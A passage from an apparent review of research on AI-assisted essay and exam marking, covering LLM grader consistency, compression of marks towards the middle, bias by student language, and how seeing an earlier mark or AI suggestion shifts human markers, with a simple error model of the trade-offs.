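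More recent studies have varied how much a model reasons before it gives a mark. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (Frohn, 2026) used 900 conversations in which students explained their answers to mathematics questions. A little reasoning raised GPT-5.4's agreement with human markers (Cohen's kappa) from 0.70 to 0.76, but lowered the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini's from 0.76 to 0.71. More reasoning brought Mini back to 0.76. In Lin's study, extra reasoning changed the average mark by at most 0.6 per cent of full marks, but made marks more repeatable. One model's standard deviation between runs fell from 8 to 4 per cent of full marks. Neither Frohn nor Lin changed the order of comments and marks, so it remains unclear how order affects current models' average mark and spread.

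The order also affects how useful the comments are to a teacher. If the mark comes first, the model writes comments to fit it. *Teach-to-Reason with Scoring* presents this as an advantage because the explanation then matches the score, but the model will also write a matching explanation for a wrong mark. The tutors in the Carnegie Mellon experiment followed more wrong verdicts when the verdicts came with written reasons.

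A mark already in the prompt can also influence the model. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) added a randomly chosen score to some prompts, presented it as a genuine earlier score, and concluded that such scores compromise the model's independence. Software that receives the teacher's mark before producing its own therefore can't be relied on for an independent second opinion.

### Repeating a mark and getting it right

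Current models usually give the same work a similar mark each time. When Corsi and colleagues had each model mark 165 assignments five times, Gemini gave the same degree class every time for 99.4 per cent of them, Claude for 98.2 per cent and GPT for 86.7 per cent. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a Gemini model marked 435 geometry exams four times and reached the same pass or fail decision every time for 94.7 per cent of them.

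*Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) separates this consistency from agreement with human experts, since a model can make the same mistake every time. The geometry marks were consistent and close to the human marks, and the average of the four runs differed from them by less than two points out of 40. In Frohn's study, models agreed with themselves at a kappa of 0.89 to 0.97 but with human markers at only 0.56 to 0.76. In Lin's study, the most repeatable marks were for questions on which the models gave nearly every answer the same mark.

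Averaging several runs helps only with the part of the error that changes between runs:

average squared error = severity² + script-specific error² + run-to-run variance / number of runs

The three terms correspond to a human marker's severity, reactions to particular scripts and state on the day. In Sunkavalli's data, differences in severity between models had a variance of 4,048, their stable disagreements over particular essays 3,471, and run-to-run variation 1,877. Even unlimited re-marking would therefore remove only a fifth of this variance, and these figures leave out any error that all 12 models share. Similarly, Frohn found that taking the majority verdict of up to seven runs raised kappa by less than 0.02.

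Making a model more repeatable can make it less accurate. The smallest model in Frohn's study had a kappa of 0.56 with human markers at a temperature of zero, which makes output as repeatable as possible, and 0.75 at a temperature of 1. GPT-5.4 Mini also improved at the higher temperature, from 0.67 to 0.76, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed almost no difference.

### The pull towards the middle

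The models' most characteristic error in the Cambridge-led study was compression of the mark range, with weak work given too much and strong work too little. The table shows the average of the three models' marks, weighted by each model's accuracy, relative to the human mark. The last column shows the effect on a teacher with a w of 0.5 who would otherwise have given the human mark.

| Human mark | AI mark minus human mark | Change in the teacher's mark |
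|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | +11.6 | +5.8 |
| 50–59 | +2.9 | +1.5 |
| 60–64 | −1.7 | −0.9 |
| 65–69 | −3.9 | −2.0 |
| 70 and above | −11.9 | −6.0 |

The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* says AI marks matched human degree classes around half the time. The combined AI marks matched 63 per cent of the time for Cambridge, 53 per cent for Nottingham and 35 per cent for Manchester Metropolitan. These figures average about half if each university counts equally, but Manchester Metropolitan supplied most of the assignments, so the match across all of them was only 44 per cent.

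Even these figures overstate how well the models marked. At Manchester Metropolitan, 36 per cent of the assignments had human marks in the 60s, so software that gave every student an upper second would have agreed with the human markers about as often as the AI did. At Cambridge, it would have agreed with them 53 per cent of the time. Giving every assignment its university's average mark would have produced a typical error of 9.0 marks at Cambridge (compared with 7.3 for the combined AI marks), 7.0 at Nottingham (compared with 6.7) and 11.2 at Manchester Metropolitan (compared with 10.5).

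The largest gap between universities was between Manchester Metropolitan and Cambridge, where the average error was 3.1 marks higher at Manchester Metropolitan. The mix of grades explained only 0.4 marks of this gap, although in May 2026, before this analysis, the researchers had suspected that ranges of grades caused the differences between universities. The rest of the gap came from less accurate marking of work in the same grade band, which could reflect the assignments, the students' writing or the human marking.

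Some of the pull towards the middle would appear with any imperfect second marker, because an unusually high mark often reflects a generous first marker. In the Cambridge-led study, when the human marks for two pieces of work differed by ten, the AI's marks differed by an average of only 2.7. Even if the AI's marks had been as spread out as the human ones, the correlation of about 0.47 between them would have made that average difference only 4.7.

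Sunkavalli tested for this using four sets of English-language essays, each marked by two trained human raters. He grouped the essays by the first rater's mark and compared the AI's marks with those of the second rater, whose errors were independent of the grouping. Compression remained in two sets, disappeared in one and reversed in the other, so it is a real tendency that depends on the task.

In the Cambridge-led study, the AI's marks varied less than the human marks, with a standard deviation between 46 and 83 per cent of the human figure. Stretching the AI's marks to match the human spread increased the average error by about one mark, because it also magnified the models' mistakes about which essays were good. The models' stated confidence didn't help to find those mistakes, because each model reported nearly the same confidence for every mark. Software that sends only low-confidence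 scripts to a person would therefore miss many inaccurate marks.

A second AI is also a poor check on the first. All three models erred in the same direction on 63 per cent of assignments, compared with an expected 19 per cent if their errors were independent. That comparison overstates the problem somewhat, because a single mistaken human mark makes all three models look wrong in the same direction. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar exam answer that three examiners marked 1, 7 and 8, while three AI models gave it 5.5, 6 and 5.5. The examiner who gave 1 objected that the answer left out the decisive legal provision. One of the models identified the same omission and still gave 5.5, so the models' agreement doesn't settle how many marks the omission should lose.

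### Differences between groups of students

An AI can also mark some students more harshly than others. The best-known example involves an older model. According to *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026), researchers at the American testing organisation ETS found that ChatGPT marked Asian American students' writing 1.1 points lower than human graders did on a six-point scale, compared with 0.9 points lower for white, Black and Hispanic students. Adding 0.9 to every mark would correct most of the harshness but leave Asian American students' marks 0.2 points below those the human graders gave.

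Newer tests suggest that language may be one source of such gaps. *AI-based scoring systematically underestimates conceptual understanding of linguistically weak students' explanations* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini scored these students' physics explanations lower than their understanding warranted. The models were supposed to mark only understanding, so a teacher who accepted their scores would unintentionally penalise weak writing.

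*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) tested a specially trained model on 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. Among essays in the same proficiency band, the model's scores differed systematically by the writer's first language. These differences may reflect real differences in writing quality rather than bias, since each band covers a range of ability. Settling the question would require more detailed human scores or an independent second rating.

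The Cambridge-led study found one way such bias could arise in psychology essays. Longer work and richer vocabulary went with higher marks from both people and AI, but more complex sentences went with higher marks only from the AI. Measures of the writing, together with the university, explained 32 to 37 per cent of the variation in each model's marks, compared with 11 per cent for human marks. Part of that gap is unsurprising, because human marks vary more for other reasons, including markers' inconsistency. Corsi and colleagues didn't compare groups of students, but they note that these features of writing vary with language background and schooling.

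## Agreement between markers who see an earlier judgement

Two examiners agree much more when the second can see the first's mark. Exam boards faced this problem long before AI, because second examiners often re-mark scripts that still show the first mark. A similar problem arises when teachers see an AI's mark before giving their own. Their marks may be close to the AI's because they saw it, so a close match is not necessarily evidence that the AI marks well.

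Murphy showed in *Removing the marks from examination scripts before remarking them* (1979), a paper in the research library of the exam board AQA, that examiners' marks were closer to the original marks when they could see them. Two senior examiners re-marked the same 200 scripts from a British school examination, half with the original marks and comments still on them and half with these removed. According to *Research into alternative marking review processes for exams* (2015), a report from England's exam regulator, Ofqual, the new marks differed from the originals by an average of 2.74 marks when the originals were visible and 5.51 when they were not. The correlations with the original marks were 0.94 and 0.87 respectively.

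The sighted and blind halves contained different scripts, though, so the sighted half might just have been easier to mark. Vidal Rodeiro removed that doubt in 2007 by having examiners mark the same scripts both sighted and blind.

### Greek and English scripts marked again

Vidal Rodeiro took 200 scripts from each of two GCSE papers, Classical Greek verse (marked out of 60) and English literature and imaginative writing (out of 40). In each subject, two senior or experienced examiners re-marked all 200. Each examiner saw the original marks and comments on 100 scripts and had clean copies of the other 100. The halves were swapped between the two, so every script got one sighted and one blind mark. Two less experienced assistant examiners also marked 100 clean scripts each. The table compares all these marks with the originals.

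| | Assistants, blind | Seniors, blind | Seniors, sighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greek: same mark as the original (%) | 16 | 17 | 50 |
| Greek: average difference (marks) | 2.16 | 1.97 | 0.67 |
| Greek: correlation with the original | 0.954 | 0.959 | 0.994 |
| English: same mark as the original (%) | 8 | 3 | 36 |
| English: average difference (marks) | 4.49 | 5.64 | 1.84 |
| English: correlation with the original | 0.695 | 0.659 | 0.935 |

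The principal examiner had to settle the mark for any script whose new mark differed from the original by more than 10% of the marks available. In English, that happened with 103 of the seniors' 200 blind marks and 23 of their sighted ones. In Greek, it happened with five blind marks and no sighted ones.

The weighted-average model gives a rough estimate of the original mark's influence. If seeing the original mark closes a share w of the gap, the average sighted difference should be 1 − w times the average blind one. For the seniors, the ratio is 0.34 in Greek and 0.33 in English, so w is about two-thirds in both subjects. That is well above the range Bailey and colleagues found in advice-taking experiments, but the seniors saw comments as well as a mark, and the mark came from a trained colleague.

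Seeing the original marks also hid a difference in severity. In English, the senior examiners' average was 3.2 marks above the original average when they marked blind, but only about 0.65 above when they could see the original marks. A board that looked only at the sighted marks would have had little reason to suspect that its senior examiners were using a different standard from the original markers.

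The examiners still seem to have read the scripts that were annotated. They marked five or six scripts an hour with or without annotations, although some had expected the annotated ones to go faster. So the extra agreement probably came from how they judged what they read, rather than from failing to check it.

### Whether the sighted marks were better

Vidal Rodeiro offers two explanations for the results. The first is that examiners can't help being influenced by an earlier judgement, however hard they try to form their own. The second is that they can see from the comments why the first examiner gave the mark, perhaps because the comments point to something in the answer that they would have missed, and so they agree for good reason. Agreement with the original mark would be higher in either case, so higher agreement doesn't show which explanation is right.

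If examiners who saw the original marks contributed judgement of their own, their marks should be closer than the originals to those of other examiners who marked blind. In Greek, their marks correlated at 0.955 with the assistants' blind marks and 0.964 with the seniors', compared with 0.954 and 0.959 for the original marks. Seeing the original marks produced near-perfect agreement with the original examiner but hardly increased agreement with the blind examiners.

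The English results are more favourable to sighted marking. The sighted marks correlated at 0.742 with the assistants' blind marks and 0.728 with the seniors', compared with 0.695 and 0.659 for the original marks. With 200 scripts, gains of this size are unlikely to be due to chance. They are also close to the most one could expect from a second opinion. Based on the published correlations and spreads, averaging the original mark with a senior's blind mark would have given a correlation of about 0.75 with the assistants' marks, only slightly higher than the sighted marks' 0.74.

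Examiners who moved two-thirds of the way to a mark they had seen could still add nearly as much as an independent examiner, because when two markers are about equally good, giving the second one's own view a third of the weight captures most of the benefit of combining them. The original marks also came from several examiners, so they didn't all share one error, as an AI's marks might.

The 0.935 in the English figures can't be read as the reliability of the marking, because examiners who worked independently correlated at only 0.66 to 0.70, whether with the original marks or with each other. The correlations also don't measure severity. Seeing the original marks moved the seniors about two and a half marks from their blind standard towards the original one. Whether that made their marking better or worse depends on which standard was right, and Vidal Rodeiro had no definitive mark to settle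 this.

If second markers agree more with first markers mainly because the first markers' comments are useful, comments should raise agreement even when the mark is hidden. *Marking essays on screen* (Shaw, 2008) describes a 1996 test of this by Newton. Some second markers got scripts with the first marks obscured but the comments still legible, and others got scripts with both obscured. The correlation between first and second marks was a little higher when the comments were legible, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that seeing the mark itself accounts for most of the increase in agreement.

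Comments can also pass on a mistake. Vidal Rodeiro cites Wilmut's 1984 point that when a first examiner misses something important, the second becomes more likely to miss it too. One of the Michigan teaching assistants worried that grading software could cause the same error of omission.

### Reviews of disputed marks

Students in England could ask for a review of their marks, and the reviewing examiner saw the original marking. Some schools complained that reviewers were approving it without properly checking it. To test sighted marking, Ofqual had 32 examiners re-mark scripts from three exam units using four procedures. It used a better benchmark, estimating each script's true score as the average of several independent blind marks.

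Two markers who marked blind and then agreed on a mark came closest to the true score. The ordinary sighted review came second, behind by about five or six per cent of scripts. A single blind re-mark did worse than the sighted review, even though the benchmark slightly favoured it because Ofqual had averaged the single blind marks to make the benchmark.

This result mostly compares two judgements with one, which limits its value as a defence of sighted marking. A reviewer who keeps a sound mark and corrects a bad one draws on both examiners' work. A blind re-mark discards the first examiner's work and can introduce new mistakes, such as missing part of an answer. The fair comparison is between a sighted second judgement and an independent one, and in that comparison the independent one did modestly better but cost more.

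Ofqual also tried discarding any change within the board's marking tolerance, on the theory that a small change only replaces one legitimate mark with another. This made the marks less accurate, so the reviewers' small corrections had evidently improved accuracy overall, even though the reviewers could see the original mark.

### How much a second marker adds

Ofqual's *Review of Double Marking Research* (2014) reserves the term "double marking" for two examiners who assess each script independently. Recent gains from this method are small. One study in the review, by Black, used 512,224 marks from live exams and found only slight improvements over single marking. A benefit this small could easily disappear if the examiners' judgements became less independent.

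In *An Investigation of Targeted Double Marking for GCSE and GCE*, Fearnley (2005) had assistant examiners mark the same 100 scripts for each of two papers, GCSE English (out of 54) and AS-level business studies (out of 55). Half of the examiners marked clean copies, while the other half worked in pairs in which the second examiner saw the first one's marks and comments. Fearnley then measured how much closer a pair's average came to a senior examiner's blind marks than one examiner's marks did alone.

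| Marks gained by averaging a pair | English | Business studies |
|---|---|---|
| Clean scripts, random pairs | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Clean scripts, matched pairs | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Annotated scripts, matched pairs | 0.4 | 0.0 |

Each matched pair combined two examiners of similar consistency, ideally one severe and one lenient. All the pairs with annotated scripts were matched, so the third row should be compared with the second. This comparison shows that seeing the annotations reduced the gain by only 0.2 of a mark in English but eliminated it in business studies.

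The zero in business studies probably has another cause. The examiners with annotated scripts gave 28.2 marks on average, while the senior examiner gave 22.8. Averaging two lenient examiners' marks produces a lenient mark, whether or not one has seen the other's work. Seeing the annotations didn't cause this leniency, because the first examiners in those pairs, who had seen nobody's marks, already averaged about 28.4. The group happened to contain lenient markers. Fearnley's experiment is therefore weaker evidence against sighted marking than it appears from its headline figures.

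The signs of influence are clearer within pairs. Among pairs with clean scripts, the two examiners' average marks differed significantly in five of eight pairs in each subject. With annotated scripts, they differed significantly in two of eight pairs in English and one of seven in business studies.

Seeing earlier marks may have influenced senior examiners too. One senior English examiner marked scripts that showed the marks of two assistants, and his marks correlated with theirs at 0.92 and 0.96. Both assistants were severe, averaging about 32.5. He averaged 33.6, while the senior examiner with clean scripts averaged 35.1 and the assistants as a whole averaged more than 36. Nobody recorded what he would have given blind, so he may have been a severe marker anyway, but the pattern is what one would expect if seeing the two assistants' marks had lowered his.

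### Labels suggested by a language model

The closest counterpart with AI comes from annotation, in which people label pieces of text for research. Annotation resembles marking against a rubric, and researchers often use the resulting labels as the standard for testing a model. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, registered their hypotheses and then ran an experiment with 410 online annotators. In the main part, the annotators read 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about health and vaccination during the pandemic, and chose from 20 labels such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

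Some annotators saw no suggestions. Others saw GPT-4's labels as a list of "suggested tags", as a list described as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the form. The majority chose 40 per cent of GPT-4's labels without suggestions, and between 81 and 87 per cent with them, depending on the format. Saying that the tags came from AI therefore made little difference to how many of them people adopted. This fits with the exam studies, where seeing a human's mark was enough to shift examiners' own marks towards it.

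Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 as a developer might, using the human labels as the correct answers. They used F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds more of the correct labels and adds fewer wrong ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions as a list. The score for Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. Each model's own labels were the same in both comparisons, so the scores rose only because the human labels differed.

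The change would also have altered the research findings. Unassisted annotators found four excerpts in which people said they had based their vaccine decisions on data. Annotators with GPT-4's list found 19, so the rarest personal motive became one of the more common ones.

The annotators appear to have kept working when they had suggestions. They took at least as long as they did without them, and failed about as many of the questions that checked their understanding. They also felt more confident, so asking them how well they had done wouldn't have revealed the shift.

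The assisted labels may still have been the better ones. The task was subjective, the annotators had no special training, and unassisted people often disagreed, so 0.47 may understate how good GPT-4 was. Suggestions can also remind people of things they overlooked. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels what a text reveals about its writer, a model correctly flagged an Italian comment that a dish "doesn't look vegetarian" after human annotators had missed it. Those annotators saw the model's output only after making their own first judgement. The New York experiment had no equivalent of the blind third examiner, so it can't show how much of the rise from 0.47 to 0.79 came from reminding and how much from deference.

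An AI's suggestions can also influence experts. In *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), four specialists in international policy assigned topics to the paragraphs of long interviews about AI policy in India. Each worked on one transcript with GPT-4's suggestions and another without. Their average agreement with GPT-4, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.439 without suggestions and 0.715 with them.

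As a result, GPT-4 scored much higher when judged against the assisted experts than against the unassisted ones. The share of its topics that matched the experts' rose from 44 to 71 per cent, and the share of the experts' topics that it found rose from 58 to 80 per cent.

With four people and four transcripts, the size of the effect is very uncertain. Choi and colleagues report a tiny p-value, but they calculated it by treating each paragraph as separate evidence, when paragraphs from the same expert and transcript have a lot in common. One expert's agreement rose from 0.29 to 0.84 and another's only from 0.60 to 0.62, though each was working on a different transcript the second time. Unlike the online annotators, the experts worked much faster with suggestions, at 225 words a minute instead of 96, so some of their agreement may have come from reading less.

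In an earlier stage of the same study, two of the experts started from GPT-4's list of topics for a set of interviews, and mostly regrouped or deleted its entries. The other two worked from scratch. When all four merged their lists, the final 20 topics included five that GPT-4 had missed, among them policing and surveillance, which the experts insisted on keeping. If all four had started from GPT-4's list, those five might never have come up, and comparing that list with the experts' final one would then have shown no omissions.

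### Why assisted marks cannot validate the AI

Suppose a school wants to know how accurate its marking software is, and compares the AI's marks with its teachers' final marks. If the teachers saw the AI's marks first, the weighted-average model gives:

measured gap = (1 − w) × gap between the AI's mark and the mark the teacher would have given alone

The measured gap between the AI's marks and the teachers' marks shrinks as the teachers give more weight (w) to the AI's mark, whether or not the AI is right. If the AI marks eight points too high and the teachers would have been accurate alone, the measured gap is four points when w is 0.5 and less than three points at the two-thirds estimated for the senior examiners. If the teachers accept every mark, the gap is zero. The check is circular because the AI's marks have influenced the teachers' marks that the school is checking them against.

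Adding more teachers doesn't help, because they share the same error. Using the teachers' marks to correct the software doesn't solve the problem either. Sunkavalli's adjustment, which adds the average difference between human and AI marks, works only if the human marks are independent. With sighted marks and a w of 0.5, the school would remove only four of the eight points but believe the correction was complete.

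Sighted marks are still useful for finding faults in an AI marker, although close agreement with them is weak evidence that the AI marks well. If w lies between 0 and 1, the real gap is at least as large as the measured one. So if teachers overrule the AI by ten marks even after seeing its suggestion, the real disagreement is ten marks or more.

When a senior examiner checks a colleague's work by re-marking scripts with the original marks visible, the two sets of marks usually correlate above 0.95, according to Curcin. The researchers who reported those correlations acknowledged that seeing the original marks may have inflated them. Billington (2012), as described by Ofqual, compared this kind of checking with one that uses scripts a senior examiner has marked in advance, with the marks hidden. The checks with visible marks appeared to overestimate the examiners' accuracy. Boards that mark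 on screen now insert such pre-marked scripts into an examiner's ordinary work at regular intervals.

A school could test an AI similarly, by keeping a random sample of scripts on which teachers never see the AI's suggestion. Each script in the sample should have at least two blind marks, so that the AI's agreement with teachers can be compared with blind agreement between teachers. In Vidal Rodeiro's English scripts, the seniors' and assistants' blind marks correlated at 0.68. An AI that reached 0.68 with a blind examiner would be doing about as well as another examiner, but it would look like a failure if compared with the 0.93 found when marking was not blind.

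## Whether AI assistance reduces grading variance or shifts it

When markers see an AI's suggested mark, they usually disagree less with one another, but every mark also picks up part of the AI's error. Which effect matters more depends on how accurate the AI is, how far markers move towards its mark and how many people mark each script. The weighted-average model gives an exact answer if markers err independently and all give the AI's mark the same weight, w. Real markers don't quite meet either assumption, which changes the answer.

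### One marker or several

Yaniv (2012) describes a judgement as the truth plus random error plus a constant bias. To apply this to marking, suppose each marker's own mark has a random error with a mean of zero and a variance of V. The AI's mark has an average squared error of S, which includes any constant bias. A marker's final mark then contains a share 1 − w of their own error and a share w of the AI's. If n people mark the script and the school averages their marks, their personal errors partly cancel. The AI's error doesn't, because they all saw the same suggestion. The expected squared error of the average is:

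without AI: V / n

with AI: (1 − w)² × V / n + w² × S

If two markers give the AI's mark the same weight, w, the gap between their final marks is 1 − w times the original gap. The AI's mark cancels out when one final mark is subtracted from the other, so a w of 0.5 halves their disagreement however accurate the AI is.

For example, let V be 50, so that a marker is typically about seven marks out. Let the AI mark three marks too low on average, with further errors on particular scripts that have a standard deviation of six. S is then 9 + 36 = 45. These values are realistic, since a blind marker and this AI would typically differ by 9.7 marks (the square root of 95), and the Cambridge-led study found typical differences of 6.7 to 10.5 between combined AI marks and human ones. With a w of 0.5, the expected squared errors are:

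| Markers per script | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 23.75 |
| 2 | 25 | 17.5 |
| 3 | 16.7 | 15.4 |
| 4 | 12.5 | 14.4 |
| 10 | 5 | 12.5 |

The two columns are equal when:

n = V(2 − w) / (wS) = (50 × 1.5) / (0.5 × 45) = 3.3

AI assistance therefore makes marks much more accurate for coursework with a single marker, and still improves accuracy for double-marked work. It makes marks slightly less accurate for an exam script with four markers, where the typical error rises from 3.5 marks to 3.8. Assistance compares less well as more markers are added, because the assisted squared error can never fall below w² × S, or 11.25.

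*Metawisdom of the Crowd* (2023) describes this kind of trade-off as a race between individual accuracy and the diversity of judgements. The squared error of a panel's average equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their marks around that average. For four markers without AI, this is 50 − 37.5 = 12.5. With AI, it is 23.75 − 9.4 = 14.4. The panel's error rises because AI reduces the variance of the marks by about 28 but the markers' average squared error by only about 26.

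The best w also depends on the size of the panel. In this example it is 0.53 for a single marker but 0.22 for four, which would bring the panel's squared error down to 9.8. Markers who each try to make their own mark as accurate as possible will therefore give the AI more weight than is best for the panel. The panel could get the same 9.8 by marking blind and adding the AI's mark once at the end, with a weight of 0.22.

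A single marker can benefit even from an AI that is less accurate than they are. If the marker gives the AI's mark half the weight (w = 0.5), the AI reduces the marker's squared error as long as its own squared error (S) is less than three times the marker's (V), or 150 here. If the AI were typically 15 marks out (S = 225), the marker's squared error would rise from 50 to 69, but disagreement between markers would still halve.

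Single marking is less safe than the table suggests when a student's result combines many marks. Suppose a degree averages 20 modules, each marked once by a different person. Without the AI, the squared error of the average is 50 / 20 = 2.5. If all 20 markers use the AI, their own errors and the AI's script-specific errors largely cancel, leaving 1.1, but the AI's three-mark bias affects every module and adds 2.25. The total is 3.3, so the degree average is less accurate even though each module mark is more accurate. Adding 1.5 marks to every final mark would remove the bias and reduce the squared error to 1.1, provided the university knew both the bias and w.

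Such a correction can't remove an error that follows a student from module to module. *AI-based scoring systematically underestimates conceptual understanding of linguistically weak students' explanations* reports that AI scoring underrates students with weak writing. An AI with this bias will lower those students' averages however many modules they take.

### When markers differ in how far they follow the AI

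The model so far gives every marker the same w, but Himmelstein (2022) reanalysed three studies of advice-taking and found that the weights people gave to advice clustered around three values.

When w varies, deference itself becomes a source of disagreement. If the AI's mark for a script is wrong by a marks, and markers' weights are unrelated to their own errors, the variance between their final marks is:

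average of (1 − w)² × V + variance of w × a²

Suppose the AI is wrong by 12 marks, and half the markers ignore it (w = 0) while the other half copy it (w = 1). The variance of w is 0.25, so differences in deference alone add 0.25 × 144 = 36 to the variance in marks, a standard deviation of six marks. Without AI, the variance would be 50. The half who ignore the AI still disagree among themselves as much as before, which adds 25. The total is 61, so the AI has increased disagreement on this script. In this example, that happens whenever the AI is wrong by more than ten marks.

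On scripts where the AI is nearly right, the same split reduces disagreement. A department that measures only average agreement could therefore miss a few scripts where the marks have moved further apart. Those scripts are worth finding because wide disagreement between assisted markers suggests that the AI is badly wrong.

The split also removes most of the gain in accuracy. Half the markers have a squared error of 50 and the other half have the AI's 45, for an average of 47.5. If every marker instead moves halfway to the AI's mark, the average is 23.75, because the marker's errors and the AI's partly cancel. Choosing between the two marks would work much better if markers could tell which suggestions to copy, but the tutors and paid volunteers in the Carnegie Mellon experiment showed little sign that they could.

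A marker's w may also vary from script to script. In one experiment that Himmelstein describes, people estimated distances between European capitals and discounted advice that was very close to their own estimate or very far from it. If markers do the same, they will give the least weight to the AI's most extreme mistakes, which limits the effect of those mistakes on the final marks. But the gap can also be large because the marker made the mistake, and then discounting the AI's mark loses a useful correction.

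### Errors that people and AI share

A fluent essay with little content may impress both a teacher and an AI. If the two tend to make the same mistakes, the squared error of the assisted grade gains the term 2w(1 − w)C, where C is the covariance between their errors.

Suppose that 20 of the markers' error variance of 50 comes from mistakes that every marker and the AI make alike. AI assistance then lowers a single marker's squared error from 50 to 33.75, a smaller improvement than if they shared no mistakes. The average of four unassisted markers is also less accurate than it would be without shared mistakes, because averaging can't remove them. AI assistance barely changes that average's squared error, which is 27.5 without AI and 28.1 with it.

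*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) used over 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, covering tasks outside marking such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting false headlines. It simulated a procedure in which a person and an AI decide separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer decides. This was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice in all ten datasets, by 4.5 percentage points overall.

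The second person sided with the AI in 71 per cent of cases where the AI was right and the first person wrong, but rejected the AI's answer in only 47 per cent of cases where the AI was wrong and the first person right. If human and AI errors were independent, the second figure should have been at least as high as the first, because another person had already got those cases right. People evidently struggle with many of the cases that AI gets wrong. The procedure was about 12 points less accurate than people with AI advice when the AI was wrong, but the AI was wrong in only 23 per cent of cases.

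The procedure also took more human labour because it needed the second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset. Some of its advantage may come from that extra judgement, as with the two blind markers in Ofqual's study of reviews. Even so, the results support combining judgements after people have made them independently.

Giving each marker a different AI would help, though less if the AIs' errors are correlated. If four markers each used a separate AI with the same S and independent errors, their average would have a squared error of 5.9. But *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a paper on forecasting, warns that a crowd relying on a few language models has in effect only a few opinions, and that those opinions may themselves be correlated, as the three models' errors were in the Cambridge-led study. If half of each AI's squared error were common to all four, the markers'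 average would have a squared error of 10.2, which is still lower than the 12.5 without AI.

### The spread between students

AI can also reduce the variance between students, which marks are supposed to preserve. *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* reports the same compression of marks towards the middle as the Cambridge-led study.

Suppose the deserved marks in a class average 60, with a standard deviation of eight, and the AI halves every student's distance from the average, then subtracts three marks. This compression accounts for 16 of the 36 points of script-specific error variance in the main example. A student who deserves 72, a first, gets 63 from the AI on average. With a w of 0.5, the final mark is 67.5, an upper second. Two students who deserve marks 20 apart get final marks 15 apart.

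Compression doesn't necessarily make the ranking worse. In this example, it reduces the standard deviation of real differences between students from 8 to 6, but reduces that of a single marker's random errors more, from 7.1 to 4.2. The correlation between final and deserved marks therefore rises from 0.75 to 0.82. With four markers, whose errors were already small, the correlation falls slightly, from 0.91 to 0.90.

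A department looking only at its mark sheets would see the overall standard deviation fall from 10.7 to 7.3 with a single marker, but couldn't tell how much of the lost spread was random error and how much was real difference between students. Agreement between markers would also be misleading. The correlation between two assisted markers would rise from 0.56 to 0.77. If the department assumed that markers err independently, it would take the square root of 0.77 and estimate the correlation between assisted marks and deserved marks at 0.88, when the true value is 0.82.

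An AI can match the average and spread of human marks without marking accurately. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) compared AI and human marks for physics essays. Human marks averaged 66.3 with a standard deviation of 6.1. Without a marking scheme, AI marks averaged 52.4 with a standard deviation of 11.0. With a scheme and five marked examples from across the range of human marks, the AI average rose to 64.0 and the standard deviation fell to 4.3. But the human markers agreed poorly with each other on these essays, and the paper points out that an AI can learn the expected distribution of marks without learning to tell good essays from bad.

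### Studies that measured agreement and accuracy

Few studies of marking have measured both agreement and accuracy, with and without AI. *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring* (Xiao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) comes closest. In that study, ten trainee teachers with no marking experience and five experienced teachers marked 50 English essays by Chinese high school students. They first worked alone, then saw the AI's scores, explanations and confidence, and could revise their marks.

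The researchers compared each marker's scores with the original exam marks using a form of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily. The novices' average kappa rose from 0.53 to 0.66 and the experts' from 0.71 to 0.77, while the AI alone scored 0.73. The experts' marks also became less spread out, which the researchers interpret as greater consensus. Agreement and accuracy both seem to have improved, although the experts' gain in accuracy was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

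Xiao and colleagues conclude that the AI raised novices to expert level, because assisted novices didn't differ significantly from unassisted experts. With only 15 markers, the study could easily have missed a real difference. Both the novices and the tutors at Carnegie Mellon would have done better by copying the AI.

Two features of the design probably make the AI look more helpful than it was. No group marked the essays a second time without it, so some of the improvement may come from a second look. The researchers had also trained the AI on other essays from the same exams, with marks from the same pool of teachers, so markers who moved towards the AI were moving towards that pool's standard, including any habits its members shared. Matching the official standard may be the aim in an exam, but it is a narrower achievement than judging essays better. The kappas are also averages for individual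 markers, the case in which the model predicts the largest gain.

In this study, the essays that the AI graded with low confidence were also harder for people to grade, and the experts rated the confidence scores as the AI's most helpful feature, at 4.8 out of 5. In the Cambridge-led study, by contrast, the models reported nearly the same confidence for every essay.

*Enhancing graduate students' evaluative skills through AI-supported collaborative marking* (Wu, Goh and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gain, using 121 research papers by master's students in China. With AI support, the average distance between the students' marks and an expert's fell from 3.26 to 1.22, and the students' marks became more consistent. Much of the study compares these results with students' marks for their own papers, which is a weak baseline for professional marking. The AI also drew on a collection of expert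 criteria and sample papers, and a single expert supplied every benchmark mark. If the collection reflected that expert's standards, students who followed the AI would have moved towards the benchmark even if another expert would have disagreed with it. The result is good for teaching students a department's standard, but it is weaker evidence of accurate marking.

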